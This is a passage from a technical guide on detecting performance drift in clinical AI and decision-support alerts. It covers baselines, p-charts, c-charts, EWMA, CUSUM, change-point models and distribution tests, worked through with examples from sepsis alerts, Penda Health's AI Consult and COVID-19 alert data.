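Disagreement among the models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The 138 shared failures were about 5% of the scans and 23% of the main model's errors. Going by the counts, 117 were bleeds that all six models missed, most likely because the bleeds were very small.

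The value of the warnings also depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues had the system recommend a closer look when agreement was low, and assumed that the radiologist would then always be right. At a prevalence of 30%, this improved accuracy on scans that the main model had called clear by a relative 3.4%, but 1.1% of scans were reviewed needlessly. At a prevalence of 5%, the gain was only 0.41% and needless reviews rose to 1.4%. The gain would be smaller with real radiologists, since they also miss small bleeds.

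All of this concerns single scans. Fang and colleagues suggest charting the agreement level over days or weeks to detect a change in the main model's performance, but they did not test that use. Agreement could also fall because the five networks perform poorly on new patients. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a change in case mix alone might shift the signal.

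### Building the baseline

A baseline must include the flag rate's usual level and variation, and the variation takes longer to estimate. After *n* independent days, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by roughly 1/√(2(*n* − 1)) of its value, which is 29% after one week, 14% after four weeks and 10% after eight.

Most published tests of baselines come from disease surveillance, where health departments watch for unusual numbers of emergency visits. C2, a standard method in that field, compares each day's count with the mean and standard deviation of seven earlier days. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* tested longer baselines of 14 and 28 days, separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, and an adjustment for the total number of visits. New York City then tried these changes on its own data, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal,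 spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. The longer baselines and the separate weekend baseline made little difference, and the city kept the adjustment for total visits.

New York's result may not hold in other settings. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* reports that weekday effects in England are much smaller in emergency departments than in family doctors' services, some of which receive almost twice as many reports at weekends. Chen and colleagues found fewer shingles reminders on Wednesdays and weekends, so they used weekly totals. Dividing by the number of eligible patients removes most of a weekly pattern in volume, but the rate can still vary by weekday if different kinds of patients come on different days.

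Seasonal changes are harder to allow for, because a new system rarely has a year of live data. *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* found seasonal and long-term patterns as well as weekly ones, so a sepsis baseline set in July will probably be too low in January. An operator can run the model on last year's records to estimate the size of the seasonal swing, but should set the baseline's overall level from live data, because rates on past records can differ from rates in live use.

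Holidays need similar care. *Code-based Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness* explains that ESSENCE, a US surveillance system, treats holidays and the days after them separately because the rush after a clinic reopens would otherwise cause false alarms.

Shadow mode provides good baseline data, but the rate may change as soon as clinicians see the alerts. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult uses a language model to review each visit and rate the clinician's work green, yellow or red. About half the clinicians saw the ratings, and the system ran in shadow mode for the rest.

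Over 11 weeks, the share of visits in which a first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the ratings. In the shadow group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Both groups had the same model, so the fall came from a change in the clinicians' behaviour. A monitor with only a shadow-mode baseline would have flagged the fall as output drift. Hospitals should therefore collect a new baseline after launch and, if they can, keep a small shadow group for comparison, although withholding useful alerts from that group is ethically difficult.

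### Variation that the simple formula misses

The formula for the standard deviation assumes that every patient has the same chance of a flag every day, but in practice the underlying rate varies from day to day. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard deviation at 415 patients a day rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 points. At 4,150 patients a day, it more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.1 points.

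Large health systems are therefore the most likely to set limits that are too tight. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes this problem for large samples in general. To check for it, an operator only has to compare the baseline's observed variance with the variance that the formula predicts. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids at three hospital sites, found significantly more variation than predicted at each site and switched to a chart with adjusted limits.

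*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* found that the variance between hospitals in national audit data on heart care was about 4.4 times the predicted variance, which would make limits about twice as wide. Each hospital still has to measure its own day-to-day variation, because this figure only describes differences between hospitals.

Successive days are also not independent, because the same inpatients are counted again. A patient who stays above the threshold for a week raises seven daily rates. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.6 and shrinks by the same factor with each further day of separation, the average of 28 days is only about as reliable as the average of 7 independent days, since 28 × (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 7.

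Dependence between days also biases the usual adjustment for extra variation, which estimates the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive points. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so these differences are small. With a correlation of 0.6, the estimate is only √(1 − 0.6), or 63%, of the real standard deviation. Counting only newly flagged patients, as a share of those not yet flagged during their stay, removes most of the problem.

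### Fixed and rolling baselines

A monitor with a fixed baseline compares every new day with the same past period. Control Tower's monitor uses the training data as its baseline, which makes gradual change visible. After a few years, though, ordinary changes in medicine will have permanently moved many inputs away from the training data, and the constant warnings will soon stop being useful.

A rolling baseline adjusts to seasons and new practices, but it also adjusts to the slow drift that the monitor is meant to detect. C2 uses a seven-day baseline and skips the two days before the day being tested, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't contaminate the comparison. The baseline days are therefore six days old on average. If the flag rate rises by half a point a month, the drift puts today's rate only about 0.1 points above the baseline, far less than the daily noise of 1.7 points. The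 rate could rise from 14% to 20% in a year without the monitor detecting it.

The baseline also absorbs sudden shifts. Nine days after a step change, all seven baseline days come from after the change, so the new level looks normal. If the alarm hasn't sounded by then, it probably won't sound for that shift.

Running a rolling baseline alongside a fixed one solves most of this problem. The rolling baseline detects sudden shifts in the current season, and the fixed one, checked monthly, detects slow drift.

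The fixed baseline needs a reset after a deliberate change to the system, such as a new model version, a new threshold or a different list of eligible wards. A repair can also require one, because the repair itself may shift the model's scores, as fixing the troponin fault did according to Mayo's log. A lasting change in case mix, such as a new cancer unit, also justifies a reset once an investigation has confirmed it. A persistent alarm alone doesn't, because resetting the baseline to silence it would build the fault into the baseline.

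Operators can avoid a gap in monitoring by running a new version in shadow mode before the switch, so its baseline is ready on the first day. They also need to know about other teams' plans. In November 2019, nobody told the Control Tower team about a scheduled server restart, and the model went down unexpectedly.

Before accepting any baseline, staff should check a sample of flagged and unflagged charts, because many malfunctions begin on the day an alert goes live.

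### Turning a language model's text into counts

A language model writes free text, which someone must sort into categories before anyone can calculate a flag rate. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version of AI Consult in which clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, the most comprehensive of which returned several paragraphs of advice. Penda could count how often clinicians pressed the button, but not how often the system made a particular recommendation.

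The 2025 version runs automatically whenever the clinician moves out of a key field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model is prompted to return a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow is advisory and appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

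The colours produce more than 8,000 countable outputs a day. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last output in at least one category was red. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups. It fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, after Penda had made the tool more reliable and begun coaching them.

The same choices arise here as with a sepsis score. The system returned between seven and eight outputs per visit, so a rate per output differs from a rate per visit. During testing, acknowledging one red alert caused the model to run again on unfinished notes, which could set off another red alert. These repeats would have sharply raised the number of alerts but had much less effect on the number of visits with any red alert.

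The prompt defines red in text, with examples of each colour. Korom and colleagues report that Penda relaxed this definition after too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories. Each such edit moves the threshold and calls for a new baseline. In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) kept the colour rules in a version-controlled prompt and required a fixed output format, which lets an operator match a shift in the colours to a specific edit. A change of the underlying model should also be recorded and followed by a new baseline.

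The colours omit a lot of information. Independent physicians rated a sample of Penda's visits for errors, and the table shows the share of those visits with an error for each final colour.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A third of the visits that ended green still contained a treatment error, and for tests, the colour was unrelated to errors. The physicians agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. This makes the difference between colours less clear, but it is unlikely to account for so many errors in green visits.

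The colour also doesn't show whether the advice is good. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A model update could double that number without changing the count of red alerts. Operators can extract further categories from the suggested action, such as whether it recommends an antibiotic or a referral, and separately count replies that don't fit the required format instead of discarding them. Experts would still have to read a regular sample, because a second AI that grades the text can also make mistakes.

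A falling red rate doesn't prove that care has improved, either. Penda showed clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against colleagues, which gave them a reason to treat patients better but also to write notes that the model wouldn't rate red. Physicians did find fewer errors among clinicians who saw the alerts in 2025, so the improvement wasn't only in how they wrote notes. But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

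## Detecting a shift in the recommendation rate

After setting a baseline, an operator needs a detector, the rule for when the monitor raises an alarm. Detectors differ mainly in how much past data they use. A chart of only today's flag rate responds within a day to a badly broken data feed, but it can take months to signal a small, lasting change. A chart that combines data from many days detects the small change sooner, but it can miss a spike that lasts only one day.

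The three Boston-area hospitals that ran the Epic model in shadow mode are a useful example for the formulas. They had about 415 hospitalisations a day and a flag rate of 14%.

### Proportion and count charts

A proportion chart, or p-chart, plots each day's flag rate, p̂ = x/n, where x is the number of patients flagged and n the number eligible. If p₀ is the baseline rate, the limits are

**p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)**

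The square root is the standard deviation of the rate, or sigma, so these are three-sigma limits. For the Boston hospitals, they are 8.9% and 19.1%. The limits widen on quiet days because n is smaller. If the baseline varied more than the formula predicts, the operator widens the limits in the same proportion.

The p-chart suits large, sudden shifts. If specificity fell to 80% and the flag rate rose to 21.4%, the chart would have an 87% chance of signalling on the first day. If the rate rose only to 17%, the chance would be about 12% a day, and the average delay would be eight days.

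A count chart, or c-chart, plots the number of alerts and ignores the number of patients. If c̄ is the average count in the baseline, the limits are

**c̄ ± 3√c̄**

The formula treats the count as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. An average of 58 flagged patients a day gives limits of about 35 and 81.

Count charts (c-charts) are useful when nobody has worked out which patients are eligible, as is common for simple alert rules. They also detect a complete stop in recommendations as well as any other method. But they need fairly steady patient numbers. Kassakian and colleagues, who used them in Oregon, had to assume that the eligible population for each rule varied by less than 20%.

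### The first COVID-19 wave as a worked example

Wong and colleagues' weekly figures for 24 hospitals in 2020 show how much the choice between the two charts matters. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day among 10,153 patients, a baseline rate of 9.07%.

Those nine weekly rates varied 1.47 times as much as the p-chart formula predicts. The table therefore gives two upper limits, one from the formula and one widened by that factor.

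| Week beginning | Flag rate | Limit | Widened limit | Alerts per day | Limit for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of first case | 9.4% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 921 | 1,012 |
| 7 days after | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 911 | 1,012 |
| 14 days after | 15.2% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1,042 | 1,012 |
| 21 days after | 20.5% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1,363 | 1,012 |

The p-chart signals in the week beginning on day 7, with either limit. The c-chart does not signal that week, because the count was slightly below average, but it does a week later. If the operator widens the c-chart's limit to match the variation in the baseline counts, the limit becomes 1,039, and the count of 1,042 only just exceeds it.

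The p-chart's early signal is less certain than it appears in the table. With only nine weeks of data, the factor of 1.47 is uncertain by about 25%. If the true factor were 25% larger, the limit in the week containing day 7 would be 10.8%, and the p-chart would also signal a week later.

A single hospital has far fewer patients, so its limits are much wider. For a hospital with 500 patients and the same baseline, the upper limit is 12.9%. If its flag rate followed the pooled one, the 10.6% in the week of day 7 would be below that limit, and the first signal would probably come the following week, at about 15%. If the hospital also lost patients at the pooled rate, it would have about 338 left by then, the limit would be 13.8%, and a given day's rate could fall below it by chance about one time in four.

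A weekly chart can signal a shift only at the end of the week. A chart of the pooled data would have signaled around day 14, at least a week before the University of Michigan paused its alerts. A chart for a 500-patient hospital would have signaled around day 21, hardly before nurses' complaints led to the pause. A daily chart could have signaled a few days earlier.

Three features of the data limit these conclusions:

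- The figures pool 24 hospitals. The rise was more consistent in large hospitals than in small ones, so a real 500-patient hospital might have followed a different curve.
- The researchers aligned each hospital's weeks to its own first case, in hindsight. A live monitor covering all the hospitals would have worked by calendar date, and rises that began on different dates would have blurred together. Nor could an operator have known to end the baseline just before the rise.
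- The same inpatients count again every day. The limits above treat each weekly average as one day's sample. If every day brought entirely new patients, a week would contain seven times as much information, and the limit for the 500-patient hospital would fall to 10.5%, just low enough for a signal in the week of day 7. The right limit lies somewhere between 10.5% and 12.9%, depending on how long patients stay.

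### Exponentially weighted moving average

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines today's flag rate with all the earlier ones and gives recent days more weight. The chart starts at z₀ = p₀, and each day the monitor calculates

**zₜ = λp̂ₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁**

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's rate has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, the day before's 12.8%, and so on. The limits are

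**p₀ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))**

where σ is the standard deviation of a single day's rate and L is usually close to 3. (In the first two weeks or so, the exact limits are slightly narrower.) With λ = 0.2, the square root equals one third, so the average is as steady as a plain average of nine days. For the Boston hospitals, the limits are 12.3% and 15.7%.

If the flag rate rose to 17% and stayed there, the EWMA would climb to 14.6% on the first day, then to 15.1%, 15.5% and 15.8%, crossing the limit on the fourth. The p-chart would take eight days on average. If the operator compares the average with a fixed baseline, a slow drift of half a percentage point a month would cross the limit after about three and a half months, though random variation could make it cross sooner.

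The EWMA can miss a short spike. If the rate jumped to 21% for one day, perhaps because of a faulty batch of laboratory results, a p-chart would signal, but the EWMA would reach only 15.4% before falling back. In a 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts, the family that includes p-charts and c-charts, for isolated errors, and the EWMA and the cumulative sum for a lasting change in the mean. Since the charts use the same counts, an operator can run a p-chart and an EWMA side by side.

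The EWMA has no advantage when the rate climbs steeply. At the 500-patient hospital in the COVID-19 example, a weekly EWMA would have signalled in the week of day 14, the same week as the p-chart.

### Cumulative sum

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence for one particular change. The operator first specifies the flag rate that the chart should detect, p₁, as well as the baseline rate p₀. The monitor then takes the eligible patients one at a time and gives each a weight:

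**W = ln(p₁/p₀) if the system flags the patient**

**W = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not**

These are Bernoulli log-likelihood weights. A Bernoulli variable has two possible values, here flagged and not flagged, and the weight is the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at rate p₁ than at rate p₀. The monitor adds each weight to a running total that can't fall below zero:

**Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)**

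It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, h.

To detect a rise in the flag rate from 14% to 17%, the monitor adds 0.194 to a running total for each flagged patient and subtracts 0.036 for each unflagged patient. On an ordinary day at the Boston hospitals, 58 flagged patients add 11.3 and the other 357 subtract 12.7, so the total tends to return to zero. At a flag rate of 17%, the daily additions exceed the subtractions by about 1.5, so the total rises. The additions and subtractions are equal at a flag rate of 15.5%.

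The floor at zero keeps the statistic from falling far below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay detection of a later fault. Detecting a drop in the flag rate requires a second CUSUM, with p₁ set below the baseline, for example at 11%. With h = 7, the two charts together would give about one false alarm a year if patients are independent, and the upward chart would detect a rise to 17% after about 1,700 patients, or four days.

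The next table compares the methods' average detection delays, in days, for three sizes of rise from 14%. The EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 3. Each method would give at most about one false alarm a year. The figures come from standard approximations that assume independent patients and a steady underlying rate, so real delays would be longer and false alarms more frequent.

| New flag rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM for 17% |
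|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | About 100 | About 30 | About 40 |
| 17% | 8 | 4 to 5 | 4 |
| 21.4% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The CUSUM detects a shift to 15% more slowly than the EWMA because 15% is below the CUSUM's balance point. An operator who wants to detect a one-point rise quickly should set p₁ closer to the baseline.

A CUSUM processes patients one at a time, so it can also adjust for differences between them. The operator replaces p₀ with each patient's expected probability of being flagged and chooses an odds ratio R to detect. The weight becomes ln(R/(1 − p₀ + Rp₀)) for a flagged patient and −ln(1 − p₀ + Rp₀) for an unflagged one. A rise in the flag rate from 14% to 17% corresponds to R = 1.26.

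In the Boston study, the flag rate was about 1% for patients under 34 and 35% for those over 69. At these rates, a flag would add 0.23 to the chart's total for a young patient and 0.14 for an old one, while an unflagged patient would subtract 0.003 if young and 0.087 if old. An influx of older patients would bring more flags without pushing the total upwards. The chart would therefore not warn staff of the increase, so they would also need a plain count of flags.

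Feng and colleagues note that the CUSUM and the EWMA both assume a known mean and variance before the shift. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht point out that a CUSUM usually needs a fixed reference value, which is hard to supply when alert counts drift. The CUSUM also assumes independent observations, and their counts were not independent. One remedy, which Feng and colleagues suggest for seasonal data, is to model the expected value for each day and chart how far the actual value differs from it.

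### Change-point models

A change-point model doesn't need a baseline rate or a specified size of shift. It takes a recent stretch of data, considers every date on which the rate might have changed, and asks how much better two separate rates fit than a single one. Suppose the system flags Y₁ of N₁ patients before a candidate date and Y₂ of N₂ after it, Y of N in total. If the counts are Poisson, the score for that date is

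**r = Y₁ ln(Y₁/N₁) + Y₂ ln(Y₂/N₂) − Y ln(Y/N)**

The score r for a candidate date is the log-likelihood with separate rates before and after that date, minus the log-likelihood with a single rate. The monitor calculates r for every candidate date and keeps the largest. If the largest score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and reports its date as the likely start of the change. The threshold has to be higher than for a single comparison, since the largest of many scores will be fairly high by chance.

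Whoever looks for the cause can compare the estimated date with the log of software changes. The date is less reliable when the rate climbs gradually, because the formula assumes a single step. For the full 14 weeks of COVID-19 data, the score is 794 for a change at day 7, 976 at day 14 and 937 at day 21, so the model places the change at day 14, a week after the p-chart's first signal.

Longer records may contain several changes. *Multiple change point analysis of hepatitis B reports in Xinjiang, China* uses the general method, which chooses the number of changes, k, and their dates so as to minimise

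**the sum of C(segment) over all k + 1 segments + βf(k)**

C measures how badly a constant level fits a segment, and the penalty βf(k) grows with the number of changes. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a change between every two consecutive days. This form suits a review of past data better than daily monitoring.

Daily monitoring is harder because the model has only a few days of data after the change. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to daily alert counts from a large teaching hospital. Their procedure takes the square root of each count to keep the variance roughly constant, then removes the weekly pattern using the past 140 days. It looks for a change within the latest 14 days and requires at least seven days before the change but only one after it. It replaces the Poisson formula with Student's t, a distribution with heavier tails, so that one unusual day does not look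 like a lasting shift.

*Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Liu, Wright and colleagues, describes a second method, which models spikes explicitly. The model combines three descriptions of the data: stable behaviour, a one-day spike, and a lasting change of level. After one unusual day, a spike and a change of level explain the data equally well, so the method waits for the next day's count before it calculates the probability of a lasting change.

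### Comparing whole distributions

The charts so far use only whether each patient was above or below the alert threshold. If the monitor stores every score, it can compare the whole distribution with the baseline. The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bands and calculates

**PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)**

where aᵢ is the share of recent scores in band i and bᵢ is the share in the baseline. Analysts usually treat a value above 0.1 as a moderate shift and one above 0.25 as a major one.

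Suppose the share of patients scoring below 10 falls from 60% to 45%, the share scoring 10 to 24 rises from 26% to 41%, and 14% still score 25 or more. The flag rate hasn't changed, but the PSI is 0.11.

The index is poor at detecting changes in the flag rate. With two bands, flagged and unflagged, a rise from 14% to 17% gives a PSI of only 0.007, and a rise from 14% to 28%, which would double the number of patients with alerts, gives only 0.12. An operator who relied on the usual cutoffs would ignore the first change and call the second moderate. With small samples, the index can also cross its cutoffs by chance.

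The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Mayo's monitor for Control Tower also uses, needs no bands. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the formula is

**D = max |F_recent(x) − F_baseline(x)|**

In the same example, D is at least 0.15 because the share of scores below 10 changes by that much. If the baseline is large and the scores are independent, a test as strict as three-sigma limits signals when D exceeds about 1.82/√n. With 415 patients a day, that threshold is 0.09, so the monitor would detect the change on the first day. A three-point change in the flag rate alone gives a D of about 0.03, which would take about 3,700 patients, or nine days, to detect. The CUSUM needs about half as many patients because it tests only for that change.

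Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can also compare several outputs at once. It uses a kernel, k, a function that is large for two similar values and small for two different ones:

**MMD² = average k within the baseline + average k within the recent data − 2 × average k between them**

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the distributions differ, recent values resemble one another more than they resemble the baseline, and the result grows.

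Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested MMD on a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020, and simulated deployment on the later years. They chose MMD after comparing several methods on data with artificial noise and swapped inputs. The detector compares the model's outputs, and they ran it daily on a moving 14-day window.

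The detector found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered blood tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of clotting. These shifts mattered clinically because, for patients with respiratory disease, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived fell by about 12 percentage points. The detector found no shift after two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test.

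The result for COVID-19 depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic with the period before it showed no shift, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over the whole pandemic evidently diluted a change that lasted a few weeks.

The detector also found differences between age groups, between patients from nursing homes and other patients, and between academic and community hospitals. Like a flag-rate chart, it would therefore respond to changes in case mix as well as to faults. Subasri and colleagues found that a significance threshold of 0.01 and samples of 1,000 hospital stays worked best for deciding when to retrain the model, but they warn that other hospitals would have to find their own settings. Their main results list the shifts the detector found but don't give an average delay or false-alarm rate,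 so an operator can't use them to compare MMD directly with a CUSUM.

### Results on real alert records

The largest test of control charts on clinical alerts studied alerts generated by simple rules rather than learned models. Kassakian and colleagues examined 226 rules at Oregon Health & Science University over five years, or 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one rule active for one month). One researcher looked at a graph of each rule's alerts and picked out 21 graphs that seemed abnormal. A second researcher checked ten of the graphs without knowing the first one's verdicts and agreed on all ten.

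The team then investigated the 21 by searching edit histories and work logs and talking to analysts and pharmacists. Four were malfunctions and eight were expected changes. The other nine remained unexplained, partly because each edit to a rule had overwritten the previous version. The researchers suspect the cases would have been easier to resolve if somebody had noticed them at the time.

They also ran c-charts on the same data, with four tests for a signal:

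1. One point lies more than three standard deviations from the average.
2. Two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
3. Eight or more consecutive points lie on the same side of the average.
4. Six or more consecutive points rise or fall steadily.

The additional tests make the charts more sensitive to small shifts but also add false alarms. In a stable series, for example, eight points in a row fall on the same side of the average by chance about once every 255 points.

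Charts were usable for 154 of the rules, because the other 72 had no stable period to serve as a baseline. The researcher had judged the graphs for 19 of these 154 rules abnormal, and the charts signalled for 18 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. The charts also signalled for 44 rules whose graphs had looked normal, so only 18 of the 62 signals (29%) matched the visual judgement.

Both percentages compare the charts with one person's visual judgment rather than with confirmed faults, so they don't measure how well the charts find malfunctions. The study reports chart signals for three of the four malfunctions, or about 5% of the 62 rules with a signal. The true share could be higher, because nine abnormal graphs went unexplained and the team did not investigate the 44 extra signals. The charts also used an average taken over the whole period, including any fault, whereas a live monitor would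 have only past data.

The four malfunctions differed in how easy they were to see.

| Alert | What went wrong | Effect on the count | How it was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the patient's height before chemotherapy | The clinic's entry in the record system closed | Fell to zero | Chart, test 1 |
| Use the standard order set for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | Pharmacy maintenance replaced the drug entry that triggered the alert | Fell from 60–100 a month to under 10 | Chart, tests 2 and 3 |
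| Prescribe an antiplatelet drug in coronary artery disease | Somebody edited the rule | At least doubled | Chart, tests 1, 2 and 3 |
| Give the influenza vaccine before discharge | Nobody switched the rule back on for two winters | Winter peak missing | Graph, by eye |

A chart with one average for the whole year works poorly for the influenza alert because the alert does not fire in summer. An operator would have to compare each winter with earlier winters. The antiplatelet alert count rose on the day of the edit, although the edit widened the list of drugs that suppress the alert and should have lowered the count. The pharmacy staff could not explain the rise.

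Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four before the study, which is a good reason to use charts despite their false alarms. But at the rate found in Oregon, a hospital with 200 alert rules would have only one or two malfunctions a year. If each rule's chart gave one false alarm a year, staff would have to investigate about 200 false alarms to find those malfunctions. A hospital that monitors a few AI models would have far fewer false alarms to investigate.

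Even elaborate statistical models have to be matched to the fault. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tried six models on four alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital that had known faults. Five of the models detected the faults in the lead-test reminder and in a reminder about pneumococcal vaccination. These five included Poisson and Bayesian change-point models and ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier ones. The sixth, a change-point method that compares medians, detected the fault in the amiodarone reminder, whose firing rate had declined over years. The abstract names no model that detected the fault in the aspirin reminder. Four alerts are too few to rank the models, but a hospital that relied on any one model could have missed a fault that another would have found.

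The best available figures for delay on real alert counts come from Liu and colleagues, who tested their two methods on 14 rules with 22 known changes, some of them deliberate edits. With the threshold set so that 1% of normal days gave a false alarm, the method that separates spikes from lasting changes had a mean delay of 3.3 days. At 5%, the mean was 1.2 days. Both means count a missed change as a 14-day delay. Even the 1% setting would produce three or four false alarms a year for each rule.

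When Liu and colleagues multiplied the counts of four normal rules by 1.5 or 2, or cut them by a third or a half, their method usually did much better than chance. When they raised the counts by only a fifth or cut them by a sixth, every method in the comparison performed close to random guessing. A rise of a fifth would take a flag rate from 14% to 16.8%, almost exactly the rise that a CUSUM should detect in four days at the Boston hospitals if patients are independent. The results aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues had only raw counts with no number of eligible patients, and the other methods in their test searched just 14 days of data. But their counts came from a working hospital, whereas the four-day figure was calculated from a formula.

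## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

To set an alarm threshold, an operator decides how many false alarms a year the staff can investigate and works back to the limit. If each check has a probability α of a false alarm, a stable chart runs for 1/α checks on average before it raises one. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to control charts in health care, gives the standard example. With normally distributed data, a point falls outside three-sigma limits with probability 0.0027, so the average run length is about 370 checks. Over a year,

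**false alarms = number of charts × checks per year × α**

A three-sigma chart checked daily gives about one false alarm a year, so 200 such charts give about 200. A single chart would give one every seven years if checked weekly and about 24 a year if checked hourly.

The same arithmetic applies to an alarm that sounds when the system stops flagging patients. The three Boston-area hospitals had about 58 flagged patients a day, which gives about 21,000 gaps between flags in a year. If flags arrive at random around the clock, about 15 of those gaps will last at least three hours by chance, but only one or two will last at least four. Waiting four hours instead of three before raising an alarm therefore prevents most of the false alarms.

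The average run length is a mean, and individual charts vary widely around it. At α = 0.0027, 10% of stable charts raise a false alarm within their first 39 days, while 37% go a year without one. An alarm in the first month therefore doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

The figure of 0.0027 is also wrong for small groups, because their counts are skewed. On a ward of 20 patients with a normal flag rate of 14%, flagging eight patients crosses the upper three-sigma limit, and this happens by chance about 1.4 times a year. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart cannot signal a fall, even if the system stops flagging anyone on that ward.

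### Thresholds for a cumulative sum

A CUSUM carries evidence over from one patient to the next, so its checks don't have a fixed false-alarm probability. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that a threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h observations. The Boston hospitals see about 151,000 patients a year, so h = 11.9 guarantees an average of at least about a year between false alarms.

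That guarantee is very cautious, since h = 7 already gives only about one false alarm a year. With h = 11.9, the chart would take seven days on average to detect a rise from 14% to 17%, instead of four. Halme and Koivunen note that an exact threshold usually has to come from simulation. The operator simulates many years of data with a stable recommendation rate, runs the chart on them and adjusts h until the average number of false alarms matches the target.

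The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For the Boston chart, doubling that time delays detection of a rise to 17% by about 200 patients, or half a day.

### Many charts at once

Mayo Clinic's monitor for Control Tower tests each of the model's 126 inputs and marks an input red if it differs from the training data at P = 0.05. If nothing had drifted and the inputs were independent, about six would still be red by chance, and the probability of none being red would be less than 1%. This does little harm at Mayo because, as Faust and colleagues report, the colours only guide an analyst who reviews the screens twice a week, usually in five to ten minutes. An automatic alarm with the same cutoff would sound at almost every check.

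The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated false-alarm probability by the number of charts. It works even when the charts are correlated, as they are when the same patients appear in several charts. The correction lengthens the detection delay, by an amount that depends heavily on the type of chart. The table shows average delays for a rise from 14% to 17%, with one false alarm a year in total across all the charts. It assumes 415 independent patients a day on each chart.

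| Flag rates monitored | p-chart limit | p-chart delay | CUSUM threshold | CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 sigma | 8 days | 7.0 | 4 days |
| 10 | 3.6 sigma | About 20 days | 9.3 | 6 days |
| 200 | 4.35 sigma | About 100 days | 12.3 | 8 days |

A p-chart signals only when a single day's rate crosses the limit, and days extreme enough to cross 4.35 sigma are rare even after the rise. A CUSUM adds up evidence across days, so a stricter threshold delays its alarm only a little. An operator who has many charts and cares about modest shifts should therefore apply the correction to a CUSUM rather than a p-chart. For a larger rise, to 21.4%, the p-chart's delay would still be only about two days at the strictest limit.

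Even a very strict threshold produces some false alarms when a system monitors enough charts. England's national mortality surveillance covered 16,470 combinations of 135 hospital trusts and 122 diagnosis and procedure groups, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* calculates that chance alone could have produced up to 17 alarms a year, or 49 of the 255 that the system raised over three years.

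The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common faults are. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* describes 2,000 simulated charts of 24 points, 1,000 of which had a shift of two standard deviations in the second half. Two rules for detecting unusual runs of points flagged 885 of the shifted charts and 73 of the stable ones. Those rates are good by the standards of medical tests, but if only one chart in 100 contained a shift, 1,000 charts would give about nine true signals and 72 false ones.

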